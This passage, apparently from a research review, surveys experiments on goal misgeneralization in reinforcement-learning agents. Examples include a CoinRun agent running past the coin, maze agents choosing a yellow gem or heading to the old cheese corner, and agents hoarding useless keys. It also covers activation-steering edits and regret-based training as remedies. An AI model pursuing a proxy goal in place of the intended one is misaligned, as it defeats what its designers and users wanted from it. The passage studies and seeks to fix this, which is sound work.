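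A DQN agent with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps would still be learning from the old rewards after the change. Even after 50,000 new steps, half its buffer would be out of date. Its attention to the extra ball might persist simply because the ball was still rewarded in its training data. A2C avoids this problem, and emptying the buffer when the rewards change would solve it for DQN.

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have run this full design on an artificial agent. Several have run parts of it.

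### Experiments that come close

The nearest study is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it. They trained 12 agents on a single object and 96 on one object followed by another, with 3 million steps per stage. They then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, covering 276 pairs with 100 attempts each.

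The agents kept valuing features of the first object after the second stage, even those that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young explain these results with a model much like the feature-weight models of human choice. In its simplest form, training on an object raises the values of its features equally until they add up to a fixed target. If the target is 2, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, red already has a value of 1, so red and diamond each gain 0.5. The values are now 1.5 for red, 0.5 for diamond and 1 for cross. The red cross has a total value of 2.5 and the red diamond 2, so the model predicts that the agent will prefer the red cross, by about 62% to 38%, even though it is no longer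 rewarded.

Unlike the fitted model, that calculation ignores differences between features, such as how fast agents learn them. The fitted model predicted the agents' choices well. A version that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well, so an old reward affected these agents' choices nearly as much as a recent one.

But the agents that Brown and Young used to show this persistence never encountered the old object during the second stage, so they could not learn that it no longer brought reward. If it had been in the maze, each detour towards it would have reduced their reward, and its value would probably have fallen. The result is therefore more like that of people who returned to the laboratory after days or weeks away than that of people who saw the old colour hundreds of times without payment. The experiment also measured choice rather than attention, and used only one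 training run for each sequence of objects.

*Selective Particle Attention* (2020) describes agents that had a built-in attention mechanism and caught falling shapes, only one of which earned a point. After 1,000 rounds the rewarded shape changed, but the old one stayed in play. The agents' scores dropped sharply and then recovered, but the total score does not show whether they were still chasing the old shape. In a related task with photographs, the paper suggests that the previously rewarded category may have influenced which features the mechanism selected next, but it did not test this. Neither task had a comparison group of agents that had never been rewarded for the old shape or category.

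Zhang and Cao (2026), in *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, measured how a history effect fades. Their simulated agent moved towards goals that appeared on the left in 70% of 90 trials, then equally often on both sides for another 90. While waiting for a goal in the first block, the agent drifted an average of 39 pixels to the left. In the second block, its position was indistinguishable from an agent's without memory. But Zhang and Cao built in the memory and chose how quickly it updated. At their setting, only about 4% of an old influence remains after 20 trials, so the fading was part of the design. The memory also recorded where goals had appeared, regardless of reward.

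*Dex* (2017) moved trained agents to new game environments and continued their training. Afterwards, the agents' saliency maps looked more like those of the networks they had started from than like those of agents trained only in the new environment. This is an early sign that attention can persist through retraining, but the comparison was made by eye, and it cannot separate the effect of reward from the effect of everything else the networks had learned.

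## Mazes in which the rewarded object's colour and shape come apart

In the Pong experiment, two balls that looked almost the same earned different rewards. A maze experiment can instead reward a single object whose features always occur together, such as a yellow line. The colour and the shape then have the same reward history, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other.

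### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. For example, it might walk efficiently to the wrong object. The paper distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent loses its skill and, for instance, keeps bumping into walls.

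Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is under two explanations. The first is that the agent is pursuing a goal, with the probability averaged over many possible goals. The second is that the agent is following a policy not directed at any goal, with the probability averaged over such policies. The agent has misgeneralized if its reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that had got lost. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the maze experiments use simpler checks of competence.

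Goal misgeneralization requires training that is varied enough to teach general skills, because an agent that has only memorised a route will fail altogether somewhere new. It also requires another goal that matches the intended one during training but not later. The agent may still learn the intended goal, but Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the other one when that is easier to learn or brings more frequent feedback. In their other experiments, some agents learned to go where the reward usually was, or to collect keys when only opening chests earned a reward.

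A feature-conflict test creates this separation on purpose, by offering the trained agent two objects that each have only one of the features.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

The best-known test of this kind uses a maze game from Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each level, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

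If the 102 runs were independent, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so chance does not explain the preference. Choosing the red line would have been equally consistent with the agent's training, so whether the preference is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

### A fairer choice

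Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to find out why agents chose the yellow gem over the red line. The shrunken images often left out the line, and even a visible object could be as small as a single pixel. The gem's yellow also differed slightly from the yellow line's, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. The researchers therefore redrew both objects in identical pure colours and used small five-by-five mazes, in which the shapes stayed visible.

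They also removed dead ends. In the original mazes, one object could block the only path to the other, so the agent sometimes had to touch an object it was not heading for. Langosco and colleagues excluded the levels where the red line was in the way, but a gem that blocked the way to the line would still wrongly count as a choice of the gem. The smaller mazes also cut training time from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, which made it practical to train so many agents.

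Even without dead ends, an agent may walk over one object on its way to the other. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes that contained a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object on about 20% of levels before reaching the line. They therefore count reaching an object first on 80% of levels as a full preference for it. If an agent heads for the gem on a share *p* of levels, and accidents are equally common in both directions, the expected result is:

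share of levels on which it reaches the gem first = 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

A result of 65% would then mean that the agent headed for the gem on 75% of levels. A result well above 80% would suggest that it was actively avoiding the other object. The original 89% cannot be compared with these figures, because it came from different mazes and excluded some of the forced contacts.

In the small mazes, a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took 96, so competence was easy to measure. Measuring it matters because a random agent also reaches each object about half the time, which could be mistaken for a trained agent having no preference.

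### Red and green instead of yellow

The corrected maze gave the same overall result. Of 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line, most remained competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line to the gem. An agent that simply preferred yellow to lines should have chosen the gem both times.

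The explanation lies in how the network receives the picture. A digital image stores three brightness values for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and the network receives them as three separate images, called channels. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. Against a black background, the objects appear in the channels as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
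|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (rewarded in training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

An agent could earn full reward in training by using the red channel, the green channel or both. An agent that used only the green channel could not detect the red line, so it would go to the gem and seem to prefer colour to shape. If the red line were replaced with a green one, the same agent would receive in the green channel exactly the image it had learned to seek. It would then probably go to the line and seem to prefer shape to colour.

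The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were spread unevenly across the channels, which may be why red and green lines gave such different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds, and the results for the two colours became much more alike. When they offered these agents a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. Red and green had identical reward histories, because every rewarded yellow line contained both.

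If the channel explains the apparent preference for yellow, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They did, and one preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the other (R² = 0.56). Measurement noise can explain little of the other 44%, because each agent played 1,000 levels per test and the margin of error was at most about three percentage points. Some of the remainder may arise because the relationship is not linear, but the agents probably also differed in other ways.

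The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel and still prefers the line is probably responding to its shape. Agent 8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned about both shape and colour, and that shape had more influence on its preferences.

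The channel explanation fits another experiment less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so that the goal appeared in only one channel. They expected no misgeneralization, but when the agents were given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and the researchers could not explain why. In the red channel, the yellow line is identical to the line these agents had learned to seek, so those that chose the gem must have responded to something else, perhaps the unfamiliar signal in the green channel. Some of these agents also chose a red line over a green or blue one on more than 80% of levels, which suggests they were avoiding the other colours. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think they may have been treating the green and blue lines as walls.

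An experimenter's names for features can therefore be misleading. People see yellow as a single property, but these agents could respond to either its red or its green component. An experimenter who tested only the yellow gem and the red line would have reported a preference for colour over shape and missed the green line's effect.

### The same training with a different seed

The 100 agents in each group differed only in the random seed, and changing the seed could reverse an agent's preference without affecting its competence. The seed set both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the reversal.

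When agents vary this much, even a sample of several can be misleading. Suppose half of all agents prefer red and half prefer green. Three agents picked at random would all agree a quarter of the time, and six would all agree about 3% of the time. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds, and most of the corrected agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But nobody could have told from that consistency how divided the same agents were over a green line.

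Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer differences by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels. They gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects. Only agent 439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent. Agent 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly favoured purple lines. Two agents did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.

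Testing so many agents in so many ways is bound to produce some odd results by chance. One agent appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its choices were so close to even that Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismissed the pattern as a statistical artefact. The stronger preferences are harder to attribute to chance, because each was measured over 1,000 levels. It is much less certain how common such agents are, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. If the rate were one in 500, an experimenter would need about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

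### Which equally rewarded feature wins

Although the seed matters, some features have an advantage on average. Brown and Young trained agents to reach coloured shapes in a maze and found that shape usually influenced later choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, possibly because the maze walls were also black.

Their fitted model gives each feature a strength, which works like a learning rate, and each pair of features an overlap, which measures how much training on one changes the value of the other. If both features start with no value, the share of an object's value that goes to one of them is:

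share = (its own strength + the overlap) ÷ (both strengths + 2 × the overlap)

Red has a strength of 4.5, cross 8.9 and diamond 3.5. The overlap is −0.4 between red and cross, and 0.4 between red and diamond. Training on a red cross therefore gives cross 67% of the value and red 33%, while training on a red diamond gives red 56% and diamond 44%. Consistent with these shares, the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Red was present at every reward in both cases, so its value depended on the shape it was paired with as well as on its own reward history.

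The model correctly identified the favourite in 87.7% of comparisons, excluding near-ties. The feature ranking is an average, so an individual agent's ranking could differ.

An experiment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) directly varied how often a feature was represented in an agent's input. A simulated mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which in most training levels sat on a dish. The network received one grid marking the cheese's location and a varying number of grids marking the dish's. With one grid each, agents usually went to the cheese when the two were apart, even if few training levels had separated them. With more grids for the dish, agents under ordinary training became much more likely to go to the dish. The extra grids repeated the same information, so representing a feature more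 often in the input can give it priority.

In the main version, with six grids for the dish, separating the cheese and dish in about 1% of training levels was enough to teach most agents to follow the cheese. An agent that always follows the dish loses reward only on those levels, so if they are even rarer, the lost reward may be too small for training to correct the behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents could learn from even rarer separating levels if training concentrated on the levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score. To know what an agent has learned, experimenters should therefore check the training record for rare levels that separate the features.

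### Attention as a forecast

The same ambiguity arises in networks trained without reward. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, two rules always gave the same answer. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required them to nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule, because it has one of each bracket but in the wrong order.

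All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but their answers differed on strings where the rules conflict. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. A few one-layer networks followed a third rule on the new strings and accepted any that began with an opening bracket. That rule would have failed on many training strings, so a network can use a rule in a conflict test that it does not use elsewhere.

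Li and colleagues could often use a network's attention weights on ordinary strings to predict which rule it would follow. Networks in which some attention heads tracked violations of the nesting rule usually followed that rule later. But when the researchers replaced the learned attention with equal weights, networks with one type of these heads followed the nesting rule more often, so their learned attention had been interfering with the rule it predicted. Attention weights may therefore help researchers choose which agents to test, even when they explain those agents' behaviour poorly.

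### What a conflict test measures

Researchers have used conflict tests on image classifiers for longer than on agents, and have found several ways the results can be misread. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one kind of object with the surface texture of another. Networks trained on a large set of photographs more often identified the object by its texture, while people more often identified it by its shape.

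*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score:

shape bias = correct shape answers ÷ (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

A network that names the shape in 300 of 1,000 images and the texture in 700 has a shape bias of 30%. A second network that names the shape in 60, the texture in 140 and something else in the other 800 has the same shape bias, so the score alone does not show that it usually failed to recognise either feature. Ramanauskas and Şimşek avoided this problem by reporting each agent's competence alongside its preference.

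The features may also be hard to separate. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the textures in these pictures still contain colours and parts of outlines, and that a choice between shape and texture leaves out colour. The maze test was similarly flawed because the choice between yellow and line left out the separate channels.

Even a clean conflict test shows only which feature determines the agent's choice when colour and shape conflict. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance* notes that this differs from how much a network depends on each feature in ordinary use, and that a network may still represent the other feature internally. An agent that always takes the yellow gem might still find a yellow line faster than a yellow gem when only one object is present.

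Of these maze experiments, only Brown and Young's changed the rewarded object and then continued training. Features of the first object kept much of their value, but that object was absent from the second stage, so the result does not show how long a preference lasts when the agent can still act on it but earns nothing by doing so. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on black backgrounds would be well suited to testing this. An experimenter could continue their training with a red line and a green line in each maze and reward only the red one. Agents that had relied on the green channel would probably take longer to switch than those that had relied on the red channel, partly because they would at first barely detect the red line. The experimenter could not predict this difference from the reward logs, since red and green had earned exactly the same reward. To test fairly for reward-history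 bias, the experimenter would need to identify which channel each agent used before the reward changed, and compare agents that could detect the newly rewarded object equally well.

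## A maze network drawn to where the reward used to be

The yellow line could appear anywhere in its maze, so an agent could find it only by its colour or shape. If a reward is always in the same area, an agent can also learn to go to that area, and it may keep going there after the reward has moved. Langosco and colleagues produced this kind of goal misgeneralization in two games, and a related kind in a third. Other researchers then examined the internals of one of their networks to find out what determined its moves.

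### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places instead, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

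Such an agent still touches many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similarly trained agent on 50,000 levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, with or without a jump, got the coin in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

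Langosco and colleagues used a fairer baseline, which was how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have attracted them somewhat.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Those were the only levels where running to the end and collecting the coin could earn different rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level even when the training coins were spread over only the rightmost fifth.

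Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, give a reason an agent trained without such levels runs past the coin. They trained two helper networks to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. A helper that received the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A helper that received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer called the expert less often with a coin visible (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. The agent's later layers therefore probably carried little information about the coin, though earlier layers might still have detected it.

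### A policy and a value estimate that disagree

The training algorithm, PPO, has the network output both a policy and an estimate of how valuable the current situation is. The value estimate guides the policy's training, so we might expect both to favour the same features.

In CoinRun, the agent's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the value estimate typically peaked just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to be high at the wall.

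Both rules fit the training levels, because moving right was usually correct and the wall reliably meant that a reward was close. A tester who looked only at the value estimate would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, because a network can assign a high value to a feature that its policy doesn't pursue.

### Cheese in the corner, and too many keys

In another of the games, a simulated mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese that always sat in the top-right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in an area around the corner, up to 16 squares a side. Performance improved as the area grew, but the agents relied on location until the area was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer earned full reward. A modest spread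 of locations, which was enough in CoinRun, was not enough in the maze.

The remaining game had keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed their reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

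The keys had gained priority because collecting them led to reward, but keys can attract an agent for other reasons. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square in a grid described in text. It picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. The researchers had not rewarded it for keys, and they suggest that it learned to associate keys with progress in games during its earlier training. A test for reward-history bias should therefore use an object for which the agent has no prior associations.

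### When the mouse went to the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the cheese networks in detail. It has 3.5 million weights, and during its training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. They froze its weights for their tests, in which the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

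The test used mazes with a "decision square", where the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner. The cheese also had to be outside the area where it used to be. Of 10,000 random mazes, 5,239 met both conditions. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so its tendency to go to the corner was far from absolute.

Anyone who always predicts "cheese" will therefore be right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues tried to do better with logistic regression, a method that multiplies each measurement by a fitted number, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. They used three distances:

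- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The predictions were correct for 82.4% of the mazes not used in fitting, a reduction in errors of more than a third. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew. The distance to the corner contributed most to accuracy, which fell to 75.9% without it but stayed near 82% when either of the other distances was removed.

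The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the unexpected factor, because a mouse can't walk through walls and only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues suggest that the sight of nearby cheese draws the mouse, even when the walk is long. They are less sure of this effect than of the effect of steps. Among 13 networks trained with cheese areas of different sizes, the straight-line effect vanished in three and reversed in one, while the effect of distance from the corner had the same sign in all 13.

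Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the surroundings determine which one it pursues. The statistics would look much the same if the network had a single rule that weighed the nearness of the cheese against a tendency to head for the corner. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to choose between these descriptions.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

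A network of this type turns its input picture into a stack of grids called channels, which are different from the picture's red, green and blue channels. Each channel responds to some pattern and roughly records where in the maze that pattern occurs. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for 32,768 activations in all.

Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye for mazes with the cheese in different places. In 11 of them, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese. To find out whether the network used this information, they swapped activations between mazes:

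1. Run the network on maze A and note its most likely action at the decision square.
2. Run it on maze B, which has different walls, and record the activations in the 11 channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, but overwrite those 11 channels with the values from maze B.
4. Check whether the most likely action has changed.

If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese in maze B is elsewhere, the mouse in maze A should act as if its own cheese had moved there. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the locations differed and in 11% when they matched.

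The 40% is less of a problem for the hypothesis than the 11%, because moving the cheese doesn't always change the best first step and this mouse sometimes ignores real cheese. The 11% means that the channels also affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's location.

A broader test gave weaker support. Mini and colleagues repeated the swaps in 30 mazes and averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square:

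| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese channels were sensitive to the cheese's location, but about 70% of their effect remained when the locations matched. Averaging over all squares probably dilutes the effect, because most squares in a maze leave little to decide. Even so, Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is somewhat weaker than expected if the channels tracked only the cheese.

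### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues then tried to steer the mouse directly by setting a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze. Each position in the channel's 16-by-16 grid corresponds to a place in the maze, so they could choose a destination in advance. The mouse often went to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese, even though they left the other 32,767 activations at that point in the network unchanged.

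To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. Their score for a square uses the probabilities, *p*, that the edited network gives to each correct step along the shortest path:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

For a path of three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the product is 0.432 and the score is its cube root, 0.76. Taking the root makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and a smaller edit (+1.0) to all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are probabilities per step, not chances of arriving. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour.

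The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and they effectively couldn't steer the mouse to some squares. Swapping in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner had the same weakness, and the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese that Mini and colleagues didn't find.

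They also edited all 128 channels at once. For a given maze, they recorded the activations with and without the cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese, and in many mazes had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing the maze with a copy that had an open path further into the top right. Adding this vector strengthened the mouse's tendency to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken that tendency.

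That last failure matters most for studying reward-history bias, because the pull towards the old location is the part that looks like a bias. The 11 channels track the object that the mouse was supposed to seek. Mini and colleagues could strengthen the pull towards the old location, but they could not remove it or identify the channels that produced it.

We also can't tell how much of that pull comes from reward and how much from the mouse's many thousands of visits to the corner in training. The tests used a frozen network, so they can't show how quickly the pull would fade with further training. Researchers could investigate both by continuing to train the network with the cheese placed anywhere, and doing the same with a second network that had visited the corner as often for a much smaller reward.

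### Why an edit tells us more than a reading

The picture of the maze contains the cheese, so it isn't surprising that some of the network's activations reveal where the cheese is. A probe or careful inspection can show that this information is present, and a swap tests whether the rest of the network uses it. The swap with matching cheese locations serves as a control, because it disturbs the same channels without changing the cheese's location. An edit that sends the mouse to a chosen square is stronger evidence, since random damage to the network would be very unlikely to have that effect.

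If a policy is simple enough to read as a whole, reading it is enough to find an unintended rule. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies decision-tree policies, which a person can follow from input to action, to a small grid where the goal was always in the top-right corner. Retraining on grids with randomly placed goals removed the unintended rule.

Researchers now often combine the methods when studying neural networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes that read the agent's activations did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the agent had computed information that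 was not obvious from the board. They then edited the agent's activations and could make it form and carry out different plans.

In language models, reading internal representations has been much easier than editing them to change behavior. In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, probes identified the contents of about 70% of squares and reliably found the goal's approximate position. But replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change the model's moves. Replacements worked only when the researchers made them in all layers at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the model's answer.

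*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar gap. A probe on the activations for the last 12 or so tokens of a model's reasoning could predict how settled the model was on its next action (a rank correlation of 0.77). But replacing all of those activations with ones from a case where the model preferred another action changed its choice in only 25.0% of pairs, and produced the intended action in 20.8%. A successful edit is strong evidence that a network uses a representation, but this result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use those activations, because it may store the same information elsewhere or the edit may have been too crude.

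The effect of an edit also depends on how researchers construct it. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained agents on a grid with two routes to the goal, then tried to make them prefer the upper one. A common method, which averages the activations from runs along each route and adds the difference, barely changed the probability of taking the upper route (0.43 before, 0.41 after).

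At the fork, both runs have the same input and therefore the same activations. The activations differ only after the fork, so the difference reflects where the agent ended up rather than what made it choose that route. Poupart and colleagues instead calculated which changes to the activations would make the steps along the upper route more likely. Making those changes raised the probability of that route to 0.82.

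Mini and colleagues' vectors avoid this problem because they compare two versions of the maze with the mouse at the same starting point. But if a researcher looked for a bias towards red by comparing runs that ended at red with runs that didn't, they could easily find activations that only reflect the agent's arrival. The successful method searches for whatever change produces the desired behaviour, so its success shows that the agent can be steered, but not that it already had a preference stored in that form.

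### Training on the levels where the agent falls shortest

Placing the coin at random fixed CoinRun because agents that followed the unintended rule missed rewards. As with the cheese and the dish, levels where the unintended rule fails have little effect when they are very rare. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and lies away from the corner in one level out of 100. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99 points, so training can raise its average by only 0.01.

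Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that choose levels by regret:

regret = the best possible score on a level − the agent's score on it

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 on 99 of the levels and 1 on the level with the moved cheese. A program that selects levels with high regret will therefore keep presenting that level until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. This approach is called minimax regret because it aims to minimize the agent's maximum regret.

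Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent that always goes to the corner can count as fully trained if training stops within a small margin of the best average score and the levels that separate cheese from corner make up a share of training no larger than that margin. They also proved that an agent within the same margin of the smallest possible worst-case regret can't fall short of the best possible score by more than that margin on any mix of those levels. This guarantee assumes ideal training, but real methods have to estimate regret and find the levels that separate cheese from corner.

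When the cheese was usually in a corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to have it elsewhere before the mouse reliably followed it. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest version also made small random changes to difficult levels and used the exact best score for each one. It worked in all three games tested, even when the goals differed in only 0.001% of the original levels.

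The best possible score on a level is rarely known exactly outside simple games, so the more realistic versions used the highest score the agent had achieved on that level. This estimate failed in keys and chests. In mazes with many keys and few chests, an agent that collects too many keys seldom gets a high score by luck, so its recorded best is low and its regret looks small. The version that altered levels then did worse than ordinary training.

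Armstrong and colleagues, who work partly at the company Aligned AI, took another approach in CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and no rewards, then produced two guesses about what the reward had been for. After a person picked the right guess, the agent trained on it and got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. The algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to establish why it works.

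All these methods need some access to levels where the goal is not in its usual location. When the original training set had none, regret-based training still succeeded, but only when its random changes to levels could move the cheese out of the corner.

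## A card-game agent whose rules were changed and changed back

The frozen maze network kept heading for the old corner because nothing it experienced after training could correct it. An agent that keeps learning can correct itself, but how quickly depends on what it has stored. Psychologists study this with reward revaluation, in which an outcome changes in value and the learner must decide whether to repeat a choice that used to lead to it. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic version. A rat learns to press a lever for food, then eats until it no longer wants any. The experimenter offers the lever again, without delivering food, and records whether the rat still presses it. Rats tend to stop after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. The fruit experiments of Le and colleagues applied the same logic to people's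 eye movements.

### Two paths and a swap

A version with two paths distinguishes three kinds of learner. Path A runs from a start room through a middle room to an end room that holds $10. Path B runs through three other rooms and ends at $1. The learner tries both and comes to prefer the start of path A. The experimenter then swaps the prizes and places the learner directly in each middle room, from which it discovers the change. Path B is now the better choice, and the learner chooses between the two starts again without having retraced either path from the beginning.

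An agent that learns stored values keeps one number for each room, its estimate of the reward to come. It updates a room's number only when it passes through that room. After the swap, it has learned that path A's middle room leads to just $1, but the start of path A still has its old value of 10, so the agent chooses path A and gets $1.

A learner of predicted future states stores two things separately. One is how often it expects to visit every later room, which researchers call the successor representation. The other is what each room pays. It combines them when it has to choose:

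value of a room = the sum, over all later rooms, of (expected visits to the later room × reward there)

At the start of path A, this learner predicts one visit to path A's end room and none to path B's. If we ignore any discount for delay, the start of path A was therefore worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10 before the swap. After the swap, the same predictions make it worth 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1, while the start of path B is worth 10, so the learner switches to path B at once.

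A planner stores which room leads to which and the reward in each room, and it evaluates both paths when it chooses. It also switches to path B.

The experimenter can tell the last two learners apart by swapping the routes but not the prizes, so that each middle room now leads to the other path's end room. The planner still chooses correctly. The learner of predicted states has not been back to either start, so it still predicts that path A leads to the $10 room. It makes a similar mistake when a room it used to avoid gains a large prize, because it learned its predictions while avoiding that room.

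| Learner | After the prizes swap | After the routes swap | After an avoided room gains a large prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Old choice | Old choice | Old choice |
| Predicted future states | New choice | Old choice | Old choice |
| Planner | New choice | New choice | New choice |

According to Carvalho and colleagues, people adapt to all three changes to some extent, but best when the prizes swap. People seem to combine planning with stored predictions.

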